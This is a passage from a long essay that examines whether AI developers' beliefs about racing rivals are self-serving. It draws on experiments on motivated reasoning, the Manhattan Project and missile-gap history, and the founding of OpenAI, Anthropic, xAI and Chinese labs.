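Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After the preparation time, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, and their estimates of how likely the side supporting the motion was to win elsewhere differed by 6 points. The difference in how the two sides divided money between charities was too small to distinguish from chance, so there was no clear change in what they were willing to support.

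After an hour of debate, the debaters could list more points for the other side than before, but the gaps between the two sides' beliefs were about as large. At the two online tournaments, where the economists checked again on the second day, most of the gap in factual beliefs remained. Experienced debaters showed about half as large a gap in factual beliefs as the others, but they were just as biased about which side would win. The competitions' own judges predicted the effect and, for factual beliefs, overestimated it, so the bias persists even though people in the debating world know about it.

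The online tournaments bear on the model's second prediction. The economists varied the prize for accuracy there between 5 and 50 euros. If the prize were the main thing a debater lost by holding a wrong belief, a tenfold increase should have cut the tilt in debaters' beliefs to a tenth. The increase made no clear difference, although the economists estimated that self-persuasion cost a debater about 2 euros when the prize was 50. Perhaps the prize was a minor part of what mattered to the debaters. But the economists also found that debaters had thought up more arguments for their own side and seemed not to allow for this when judging the facts. Someone who makes that mistake can't correct it by trying harder to be accurate, because the missing arguments never came to mind.

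The effect on the debaters' beliefs was also much smaller, averaging about 21% of the size found in comparable laboratory studies. To explain the gap, the economists suggest that laboratory researchers may choose unusually divisive topics and that journals may prefer to publish striking results. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to real life, though student debaters who switch sides several times in a weekend are not typical either.

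One reason to persuade yourself of something is that it helps you persuade others. In *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020), two of the same economists describe an earlier experiment in which participants took an intelligence test. Some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. In a sample of 688, those participants became about 6 percentage points more confident in their own results, even when betting money on them. The experimenters also manipulated confidence directly and found that greater confidence made people more persuasive. Among the debaters, those whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side scored higher. Believing that the company will make AI safer could therefore help a founder who must convince investors and recruits of it.

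People also act on beliefs acquired this way. In a financial advice experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017), summarised by Schwardmann and colleagues, some advisers earned a commission for recommending a particular asset. They were 17 percentage points more likely than the other advisers to choose that asset for themselves. So when AI developers stake their own money or careers on their company's approach, this is good evidence that they believe in it, but the belief could still be self-serving.

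### Testing the company that pays

Employees who test their own company's AI models are in a similar position to auditors, whose clients are the companies whose accounts they check. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgement. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

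The difference is modest and only just statistically significant. When the auditors valued the items themselves, the difference between the groups was not significant. But the experimenters had changed only a few words on a questionnaire about imaginary clients. The auditors also had good reason to be strict. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

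In another experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned extra money if it was close to the valuation made by a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

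The advisers knew their roles had influenced their valuations, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought their valuations were about $130,000 too low, but they were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. When the researchers repeated the exercise with another 112 people, 57% of the advisers bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and 25% were right. AI researchers who say they have allowed for their own bias may therefore be sincere and still have allowed for far too little.

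Some advisers received a flat fee, some received a payment that depended on the sale price, and some hoped that their client would give them more business. The method of payment made no significant difference to their private valuations, but with fewer than 20 advisers on each scheme, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money. Advisers on a flat fee also favoured their clients, although they gained nothing from it, so working for someone was enough to shift their judgement. Employees of an AI company might therefore still see the world much as the company does, even if they gave away all their shares.

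### The replacement excuse in the laboratory

In these studies, experimenters assigned people to a side and found that their beliefs shifted to favor it. Others have offered people money to do harm, and varied whether the harm would probably happen anyway.

Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013) let participants either take 10 euros and have a healthy young mouse killed, or refuse the money and have it live. About 46% of those who decided alone took the money, compared with about 76% of those who traded in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment and attributed the difference to the traders having faced the choice repeatedly, while the individuals had faced it once. When both groups faced it repeatedly, the difference disappeared. This counts against the obvious interpretation of the original result, that markets erode morals, perhaps because a trader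 can always think that another trader would do the deal.

Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested replaceability more directly. (The journal version, by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), reports the same main result.) Of 124 people who each decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0% took the 10 euros. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others in their group were doing. If anyone in the group took the money, all eight mice died, and everyone who had taken it kept their 10 euros. A participant could therefore reason that the mice were probably doomed already. In these groups 58.6% took the money, and every mouse died. (They were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died anyway, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

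Falk and Szech then replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7% of participants took 10 euros for themselves instead of donating 15 euros. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of 120 euros, 58.3% took the money. In another version, group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. About 95% took the money after someone before them had destroyed the donation, compared with 32% while it was still intact.

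The order in which people act matters in any race. "It's happening anyway" described the first person's situation poorly in each group, because the outcome still depended partly on them, and they behaved about as well as people who decided alone. Once the first person took the money, the claim became true and served as an excuse for nearly everyone else. Whether an AI developer resembles the first person or the sixth depends on when it started, and an early developer can help create the facts that later ones use as an excuse.

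Even among participants in the mouse groups who thought there was no chance that their choice mattered, about 18% refused the money. Bernard Williams's chemist might likewise have turned down a job that someone else was certain to take.

One of Falk and Szech's findings suggests that people don't always form self-serving beliefs. Participants in the charity groups estimated the chance that everyone else in their group would donate, in which case their own choice would decide the outcome. They greatly overestimated this chance, whereas people looking for an excuse to take the money should have underestimated it. A separate group of 87 uninvolved spectators, who were paid to guess accurately, gave similar answers. When participants faced the same choice again after learning that their group's donation had failed, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, so more accurate information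 made them more selfish. The replacement excuse can therefore change what people do without distorting their beliefs, and AI developers could be responding to an accurate view of their rivals.

In these experiments, the replacement would do exactly the same harm. Build-first developers claim that their replacement would do more, and Falk and Szech quote a politician who argued the same way. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, saying that Britain "would be vacating a space that would rapidly be filled" by other Western countries with fewer scruples. Falk and Szech suspect that such claims are often mere excuses, since their participants behaved worse even though they could not make that claim. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but their experiment cannot show whether the claim is true in a given case.

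Social norms may limit the excuse that someone else would otherwise do the same thing. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that participants didn't use it when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise have done so. In the journal version (2023), they wrote more cautiously that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect. Other results conflict with this. In one market experiment where traders could replace each other, moral restraint disappeared completely, although participants agreed that using the excuse was wrong.

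If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the excuse that someone else would do it anyway should be weaker in a field like germ warfare, where most scientists already think the work is wrong, than in AI, where building the most capable model wins prizes and praise. The excuse may also affect which rules people support. Holzmann (2026) tested what happens when one person refrains from consumption that causes carbon emissions but another consumer can take their place. The possibility of being replaced lowered support for a carbon price by five percentage points, but only when the revenue went into the general state budget.

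### Thinking the worst of other people

In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Rafael Di Tella and three colleagues looked for the kind of belief that Falk and Szech failed to find, a convenient low opinion of somebody else. One player divided tokens with another, who could commit a small act of corruption by accepting a side payment in return for making the tokens worth less to both of them. The experimenters let some of the first players take more of the other's tokens than the rest could. Those players took more, and they were also more likely to predict that their partner would be corrupt, even when they could win a prize for guessing correctly.

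Only the first player's opportunity to take tokens had changed, so the partners had done nothing to justify this suspicion. Bénabou and Tirole group the study with other experiments in which people use flimsy excuses for selfish behaviour. The study is also the closest laboratory parallel to a developer who comes to see rivals as reckless because that makes racing them feel acceptable.

The two experiments may differ because each participant in Falk and Szech's groups already had a sound excuse, since the donation was almost certain to fail whatever that person did. Di Tella's players needed a reason to take from a particular person, and that person's bad character would be one. If this explanation is right, we would expect AI developers to distort their beliefs about rivals' carelessness more than their beliefs about whether rivals will go ahead, because the second is easier to justify without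 distortion. No experiment has tested this.

### Bias or different starting points

Unbiased people can disagree about the same evidence. Suppose two researchers read a report concluding that careful developers make the world more dangerous. One starts out 80% confident that careful developers help, and the other 20%. Neither has anything to gain. Both think the report is equally likely to come from a good analyst, who is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time.

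Under Bayes' rule, the first researcher should put the chance that a good analyst wrote the report at 34%, and the second should put it at 60%. Both are reasoning perfectly, though the first seems to be making excuses. They have different priors, the beliefs they held before they saw the evidence, and a report that contradicts what someone already has reason to believe is more likely to be bad.

This objection seriously weakens studies that compare people who already held opinions, such as supporters and opponents of gun control. It weakens the lawsuit and debating experiments much less, because sides were assigned at random and the two groups' priors should therefore have matched. Schwardmann and colleagues checked that their debaters' priors did match. In the IQ experiments, researchers addressed the objection by recording each person's prior and calculating how an unbiased reasoner would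 have updated it.

Most people in a group can also rate themselves above average without being biased. Suppose there are ten AI companies, five careful and five careless, and none knows which kind it is. An inspection catches one of the careless companies and passes the other nine. Each of those nine should think it is more likely than not to be careful, since five of the nine are. So 90% of the companies can reasonably consider themselves probably careful when only half of them are. Bénabou and Tirole make the same point more generally. Bayes' rule requires beliefs to be right on average, but a large majority can still have slightly too high an opinion of themselves. So the fact that rival frontier developers each claim to be the responsible one doesn't by itself show that any of them has reasoned badly.

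Differing priors also complicate the popular claim that intelligent people are more prone to motivated reasoning. Bénabou and Tirole cite research by the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who were good with numbers reasoned better about neutral questions, but were more likely to twist the evidence on politically charged ones such as gun control. This idea, known as motivated numeracy, would suggest that AI researchers are especially prone to self-serving beliefs, because they are very good with numbers. However, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from self-serving beliefs, but there is no good reason to think it makes people more prone to them.

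### From ten euros to a career

The evidence is mixed on whether larger stakes produce more bias. Most of these participants stood to gain only a small sum, in an experiment that was over within hours, while some AI developers have millions of dollars and a decade of their working lives at stake. Under the formula b = p + s / c, the developers would be far more biased. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which Guy Mayraz randomly made participants "farmers" or "bakers" and asked them to forecast a price at which they would later trade. Their forecasts leaned towards the price that would profit them, and more so when they had more money at stake. But in Moore and colleagues' study the method of payment made no clear difference, and a wish to win was enough to bias the debaters.

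The best evidence about life-changing stakes comes from squatters in Argentina, some of whom received legal title to their land, more or less by chance, while their neighbours did not. Di Tella and two colleagues (2007) found that the new owners became more favourable to free markets and were more likely to say, for instance, that people can succeed on their own. This need not be self-deception, because the owners may have learned something true about their own prospects over years of ownership. An AI researcher who grows more optimistic after several years at a company could likewise be learning from the work.

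Real careers also differ from experiments in ways that could reduce bias. Colleagues argue back, bad predictions damage reputations, and people have years to reconsider. But the debaters barely changed their views after an hour of skilled opposition, and the auditors were experienced professionals. Over a career, people also have much longer than 15 minutes to collect arguments for their own side.

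Even a small effect could matter. The debaters' 7-point gap means each side moved about 3.5 points from where a neutral person would have stood. In the worked example of a developer deciding whether to enter the race, lowering its own risk by just over 2.5 points changed the decision, so a developer that underestimated its risk by 3.5 points would enter when it should have stayed out. Nobody knows whether beliefs about AI risk shift as much as beliefs about debating motions, but a shift of that size is too small for the developer to notice or for outsiders to prove.

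Debaters don't choose their side and the auditors didn't choose their imaginary client, so their beliefs show how the role affected them. AI developers do choose their employer, so experiments of this kind can suggest how far a job might shift their beliefs, but not how much they agreed with the company before they joined.

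## The claim that a rival will build it and will be worse

In Di Tella's experiment, players who could take more from a partner also thought worse of that partner. It is hard to check whether AI developers judge their rivals in the same way, because most of what the rivals will do lies in the future. Historians can check this for two nuclear races, since governments have released many of the records. In the first, scientists built a bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. In the second, American agencies guessed how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, and better intelligence later showed how many it had.

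### The bomb that Germany wasn't building

The physicists who first urged Britain and the United States to work on an atomic bomb were afraid that Hitler would get one. They had good reason, because much of the research behind nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb, was done in Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in early 1939 that a bomb might be possible and tried to put the idea out of his mind. After Germany overran Poland, he decided that the Allies needed a bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Hitler had one too. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that this argument had helped him "still my conscience".

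By 1942, fear of a German bomb had become an argument for building the American one faster. Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but it was also self-serving, because it supported the faster programme that Compton already wanted.

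Compton's assumption was fair, and half right. Germany was capable, hostile and worse than the Allies by any decent standard, and it knew that a bomb was possible, but it wasn't building one. At about the time the Americans committed themselves to building a bomb, the Germans concluded that it would take an immense effort, with resources they could hardly spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

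The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, the Allied bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that reports of German raw materials and early German interest "must be explained away" before the Allies could disregard the danger. He was asking of good news the question that Gilovich says people ask of unwelcome conclusions, "must I believe this?" Groves had a good reason to ask it, since missing a real German bomb would have been a disaster and nobody can prove that a secret project doesn't exist. But as Wellerstein points out, the uncertainty was also convenient for him, because even a slight chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

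In November 1944 the Alsos mission, which followed Allied troops into Europe to look for signs of German nuclear work, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called this evidence "irrefutable" in a passage that appears in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. He was less sure at the time, according to Wellerstein, and Groves was not convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and equipment in the spring. The first American test took place eight months after Goudsmit's team reached Strasbourg.

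Rotblat had spent most of a year at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, when he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he says the head of the British team told him that October that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Groves had already shocked him in March by remarking over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, but Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he left because of the news about Germany. As far as anyone knows, he was the only scientist who left for that reason.

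Security officers accused him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. When their evidence fell apart, they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he told them he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His departure therefore couldn't encourage colleagues to speak up the way Coxon's did at Anthropic.

### Why the others stayed

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", lists the reasons his colleagues gave him for staying on the project. The most common was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand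 would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

Curiosity and careers are self-serving reasons, but saving lives is not, and in the spring of 1945 nobody could know how long Japan would fight on. Rotblat is also a single witness, writing forty years later about people he had disagreed with. He said he couldn't guarantee that he would behave any better in a similar situation.

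Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, remembered another unselfish reason for finishing the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he describes calling a meeting in early 1945 to discuss why they were still building it when Germany was nearly beaten. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him against holding the meeting, then came and dominated the discussion. About twenty people attended. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If the army kept the bomb secret, those governments would plan the peace without knowing it existed. The group agreed that it should finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

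This was a serious argument, and the scientists had grounds to distrust the army's secrecy. The conference made the argument urgent, but it opened on 25 April 1945, and delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test. The scientists missed that deadline and carried on. Wilson later called the group's conclusion a "rationalization".

Groves was franker in his note of a March 1945 conversation with the undersecretary of war, which Byers (2002) quotes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*. Groves said that backing away from using the bomb would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but that they would still need to go ahead.

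For some of the people in charge, the race with Germany had never been the only reason to build the bomb. Byers cites the minutes of a committee that, as early as May 1943, discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. When the German reason lapsed, the scientists who had joined only to deter Hitler needed a new one, unlike those leaders, and many of them found one that let them continue the same work. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave a simpler explanation near the end of his life, saying that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

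Their experience gives AI developers a reason to state early what would make them stop, because choosing those conditions fairly is much harder once the work is going well.

### Counting Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of the missiles. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead.

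American intelligence agencies pooled their judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could record its dissent. In August 1960 they couldn't agree on one forecast, and their estimate set out three possible Soviet programmes and recorded which agency believed in which. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reproduces its conclusions. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA memorandum from May 1961, gives the same agencies' figures for mid-1961. The actual numbers come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA and declassified in 2011.

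| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, forecast of August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, forecast of August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, forecast of August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, revised September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, revised September 1961 | 10–25 (September) | 75–125 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The order of the 1960 forecasts matches the agencies' budget interests, but those interests explain less of the error than they seem to. The Air Force operated America's long-range bombers and was building its ICBMs, so it stood to gain most from a large Soviet force. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was too high by 196 launchers. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast was too high by 146, about three-quarters as much. Even the Army and Navy forecast twelve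 times the actual number. The Navy also had something to gain from a large Soviet force, because missiles that could destroy airfields strengthened the case for its new Polaris submarines, which were much harder to hit.

Honest uncertainty explains why everyone's estimates were too high. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, drafted a briefing note in February 1961 that survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the threat was too important to pass over. A 1968 talking paper in the same file adds that the analysts had declined to treat a lack of evidence for deployment as evidence that there was none. They could see that the Soviet missile worked, but not that Soviet leaders had decided,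 probably in 1958, to deploy only a few of these cumbersome rockets and wait for a better one.

The agencies differed most where they had to guess at Soviet intentions. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (1986) that the disparities were absent at first, when analysts were estimating the earliest dates by which the Soviets might have some arbitrary number of missiles. Later they had to forecast what the Soviets would choose to build. The Air Force's intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders wanted outright military superiority and would never settle for a force that only deterred attack. The Army's intelligence chief replied that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

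The Army was right, perhaps for a self-interested reason, but evidence at the time also supported its view. According to a history released by the Defense Department, an interagency group reported in April 1960 that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site. The group's chairman briefed Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, but the agency still expected the Soviets to have 150 missiles on launchers a year later.

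Dulles was under pressure too. In January 1960 senators had questioned him for hours about why the forecast had fallen since the year before, and whether the agencies had changed how they measured the threat to make it look smaller. Parkinson and Potter write that the Senate's scepticism affected the next several estimates. Overestimating an enemy wastes money, but an official who underestimates one may be blamed for a catastrophe, so the CIA could overestimate even if it didn't want more missiles. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but were less involved in Washington's disputes, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate, though they did worse on the medium-range missiles that threatened Britain.

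Good evidence arrived in 1961, and it distinguishes the two explanations better than the forecasts do. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes how the first successful spy-satellite mission, in August 1960, began to reduce the uncertainty and how another in late 1961 ended it. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the September 1961 estimate, cut the agencies' figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again. It had lowered its own figure from 200 to about 50, but it still expected about 250 by mid-1963. The joint forecast for that date was 75 to 125, and the true number was 91.

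This is the limit on wishful belief that Kunda described. When hardly anyone could see the missiles, honest caution and political pressure pushed every agency's estimates upwards. Once people could see them, most of the error disappeared, and what remained was in the estimates of the Air Force, which stood to gain from it. Its officers may have sincerely held a darker view of the Soviet Union. People who believe long-range bombing is decisive are likely to join an air force and to expect the enemy to think as they do.

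The new evidence in the September estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. American analysts had been right that they faced a serious missile power, but they had wrongly assumed that it was building the weapon they most feared, for the purpose they most feared.

### Each founder's complaint about the last

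The companies competing to build AI also analyze the competition. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015, Anthropic in 2021, xAI in 2023 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The founders of each later company had a complaint about the existing ones.

OpenAI's founders were worried about Google. In his 2015 email, Altman named it as the company that somebody else should beat, and Musk had a personal reason to agree. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes an account of an argument between Musk and Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Page hoped that digital minds would compete and that the best would win. When Musk said this would doom humanity, Page called him a "specieist". If the account is accurate, Musk had grounds to see Google as a careless rival, because one of the two people who controlled it had told him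 he didn't much mind whether humans or digital minds prevailed.

Musk's complaint about DeepMind itself was vaguer. On 19 February 2016 he wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years might not exceed 50%, but probably exceeded 10%. He added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes that second message as evidence of his dislike of DeepMind. Musk wrote it in reply to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, who had asked how far OpenAI should go to outbid companies like Google on researchers' salaries. Musk told him to go higher.

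DeepMind did not build such a mind in the next three years, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast of somewhat more than 10%. The rule of thumb about overestimating competitors is more troubling. A carmaker that follows it works harder than it needs to, and its customers benefit. But in a race where hurrying is dangerous, overestimating rivals adds to the risk, and a founder who does so as a policy has chosen in advance to err in that direction. The American missile analysts also tended to overestimate their rival, for similar reasons.

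Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their public criticism of it was mild. Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that a group inside OpenAI believed that models would keep improving as they got larger and that they needed alignment as well as size. He said the group wanted to pursue both together, which implies that OpenAI's leaders were less committed to alignment.

In February 2023, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he had meant OpenAI to be an open, non-profit counterweight to Google, but that it had become a closed, profit-maximizing company that effectively answered to Microsoft. He launched xAI that July. A year later, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence. He and his partners promised to make a single product and to protect their work from short-term commercial pressure, in an apparent reference to OpenAI.

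People who had helped build OpenAI went on to start three rivals, each time arguing that OpenAI had fallen short. Some of their complaints were probably right; OpenAI did become less open and more commercial, for instance. But OpenAI was itself the careful alternative in 2015. There is a fair chance that the next careful company's own people will say within a decade that it has fallen short too, as Coxon has now said about Anthropic.

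Amodei spent more than four years at OpenAI and Sutskever more than eight, so both had tried to change it from inside before starting their own companies. Musk left in 2018, after a dispute over who would control OpenAI. A founder worried only about a rival's carelessness would at least consider joining the most careful existing company and giving it the money and talent, so anyone arguing for a new company has to explain why that wouldn't work.

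### Whether each entry made the claim truer

Whether the claim "it will be built anyway" is true depends partly on how many companies are trying. Suppose clear signs of danger appear, and each company has a 30% chance of deciding to stop, whatever the others do. The chance that they all stop is 30% with one company, 9% with two, and about 0.2% with five. On these invented numbers, the second company to enter lowers that chance by 21 percentage points and the fifth by about half a point, so early entrants do the most to make the claim true.

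Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. One company's halt could encourage the others to stop, or a government could stop all of them at once. Still, an agreement among five companies is harder to reach than one between two.

History roughly fits this pattern. In 2015 Google was far ahead in the race to general AI, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone would probably have built large language models even without OpenAI. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and within five months the company had merged its two main AI laboratories. Google probably would not have moved so fast without a rival.

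Anthropic's entry is more ambiguous. The company says it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI then set one off anyway, which supports the claim that restraint by one company achieves little. The episode also shows that companies could choose when to release, and that one company's choice changed what the others did. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and has been one of the companies setting the pace since.

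At least three well-funded companies were already in the race when xAI arrived, so Musk had good reason to say that AI was being developed with or without him. He was less entitled to say it as a bystander, because he had promised much of OpenAI's first billion dollars. Safe Superintelligence has probably added least to the commercial rush, because it planned to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. But its example may have made superintelligence itself a respectable thing for a start-up to promise investors.

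### What China has said and done

The rival that American developers now cite most often is China. Its government certainly wants to lead in AI, and a national plan published in July 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But most of the public evidence suggests that its leaders have put other goals ahead of building superintelligence. Their "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for using AI throughout the economy, with AI agents and devices reaching more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

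Chinese officials have also talked about losing control of AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The next month China joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. But a government can make such statements without giving up much, and one that is behind in AI has an interest in rules that slow the leader, so they are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

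Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has made the best case against the claim that rivals are racing to build superintelligence. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it discourages caution and cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there is little evidence of a Chinese state drive to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans may provoke one by acting as though it already exists. A government that saw its main rival treating superintelligence as a decisive weapon would have good reason to want its own.

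The best case for this claim starts with Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate aim. These companies also have the technical ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. China's government is secretive, can direct its companies more firmly than Washington can, and could have a superintelligence project without announcing it.

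Both cases can be largely right. Several Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they are capable enough to continue after an American halt. This supports "somebody will build it" more than "China's government is racing us to it", for which there is little evidence. The missile analysts also had better evidence of their opponent's capability than of its plans, and they assumed the plan they feared most. R1 is evidence for both cases, since DeepSeek followed OpenAI quickly, but partly because OpenAI had already shown that the method worked.

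A rival could be "worse" in different ways. A Chinese company might be more careless than an American one, which outsiders can partly check. Or it might be just as careful and still put superintelligence in the hands of a one-party state. Someone with no shares in any AI company could reasonably fear that. But that fear supports several policies, including restrictions on chip exports, tighter security, a treaty or a government project, and isn't a specific argument for any one company's plan to build faster.

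### Was the China reason an afterthought?

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares charge that AI researchers began citing China only after the fact. They write that when worried people ask these researchers why they are building something so dangerous, the researchers answer that China would otherwise do it first, but "that isn't what they said when OpenAI began". Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone who really expected both outcomes to be terrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. They present their account of the researchers' psychology as a guess.

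Judging by the released emails, competition with China does not seem to have been a reason for founding OpenAI. In 2015 Altman and Musk wrote about Google, DeepMind, salaries and recruitment, and OpenAI's public announcement that December did not mention China. But Musk raised the subject long before ChatGPT led the public to ask questions. On 21 July 2017 he sent his co-founders a *New York Times* article about Beijing's new AI plan. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied that he agreed completely.

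Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported that Musk thought the non-profit structure might no longer be the right one, and that he and Sutskever agreed. If Musk had that change in mind, "another" means that China was an added reason for something the founders already favoured. We would expect motivated reasoning to look like this from outside. But ordinary reasoning looks the same when someone already leaning one way reads the news, and the article did report a new plan.

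Developers may also give a new reason because the world has changed. Few people in 2015 thought a Chinese company was close to the frontier, but this was hard to deny after DeepSeek released R1. It would count against the developers if, as at Los Alamos, one reason lapsed and another replaced it without any pause in the work. Google is still a rival, so developers have mostly added China to their list rather than replacing Google with it. The test will come if China agrees to verifiable limits or falls far behind. If developers then speed up or name a third rival, that will be some evidence that the first two were not their real reason for building.

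Musk's 2017 version of the worry also differs from the one developers usually give now, because he wrote that China would take what OpenAI had made, not that it would build superintelligence by itself. If a worse rival gets the technology this way, building it first also brings forward the day the rival has it. A developer who believes this should spend heavily on security before spending on speed.

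## Money, status and control in the founding of AI companies

On 24 June 2015, a month after suggesting that someone other than Google should build AI first, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for running the project. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Part of the researchers' pay would be equity in Altman's firm, Y Combinator, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Altman thought this "should eliminate some of the conflict", and Musk replied that he agreed with the whole plan.

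Altman had noticed that people who profit from a technology may judge it too favorably, and he proposed a sensible remedy. He also thought the research leader probably shouldn't be one of the five. But the plan didn't guard against the chance that the five would enjoy deciding the world's future and so overrate their fitness to do it.

### Wealth, standing and power

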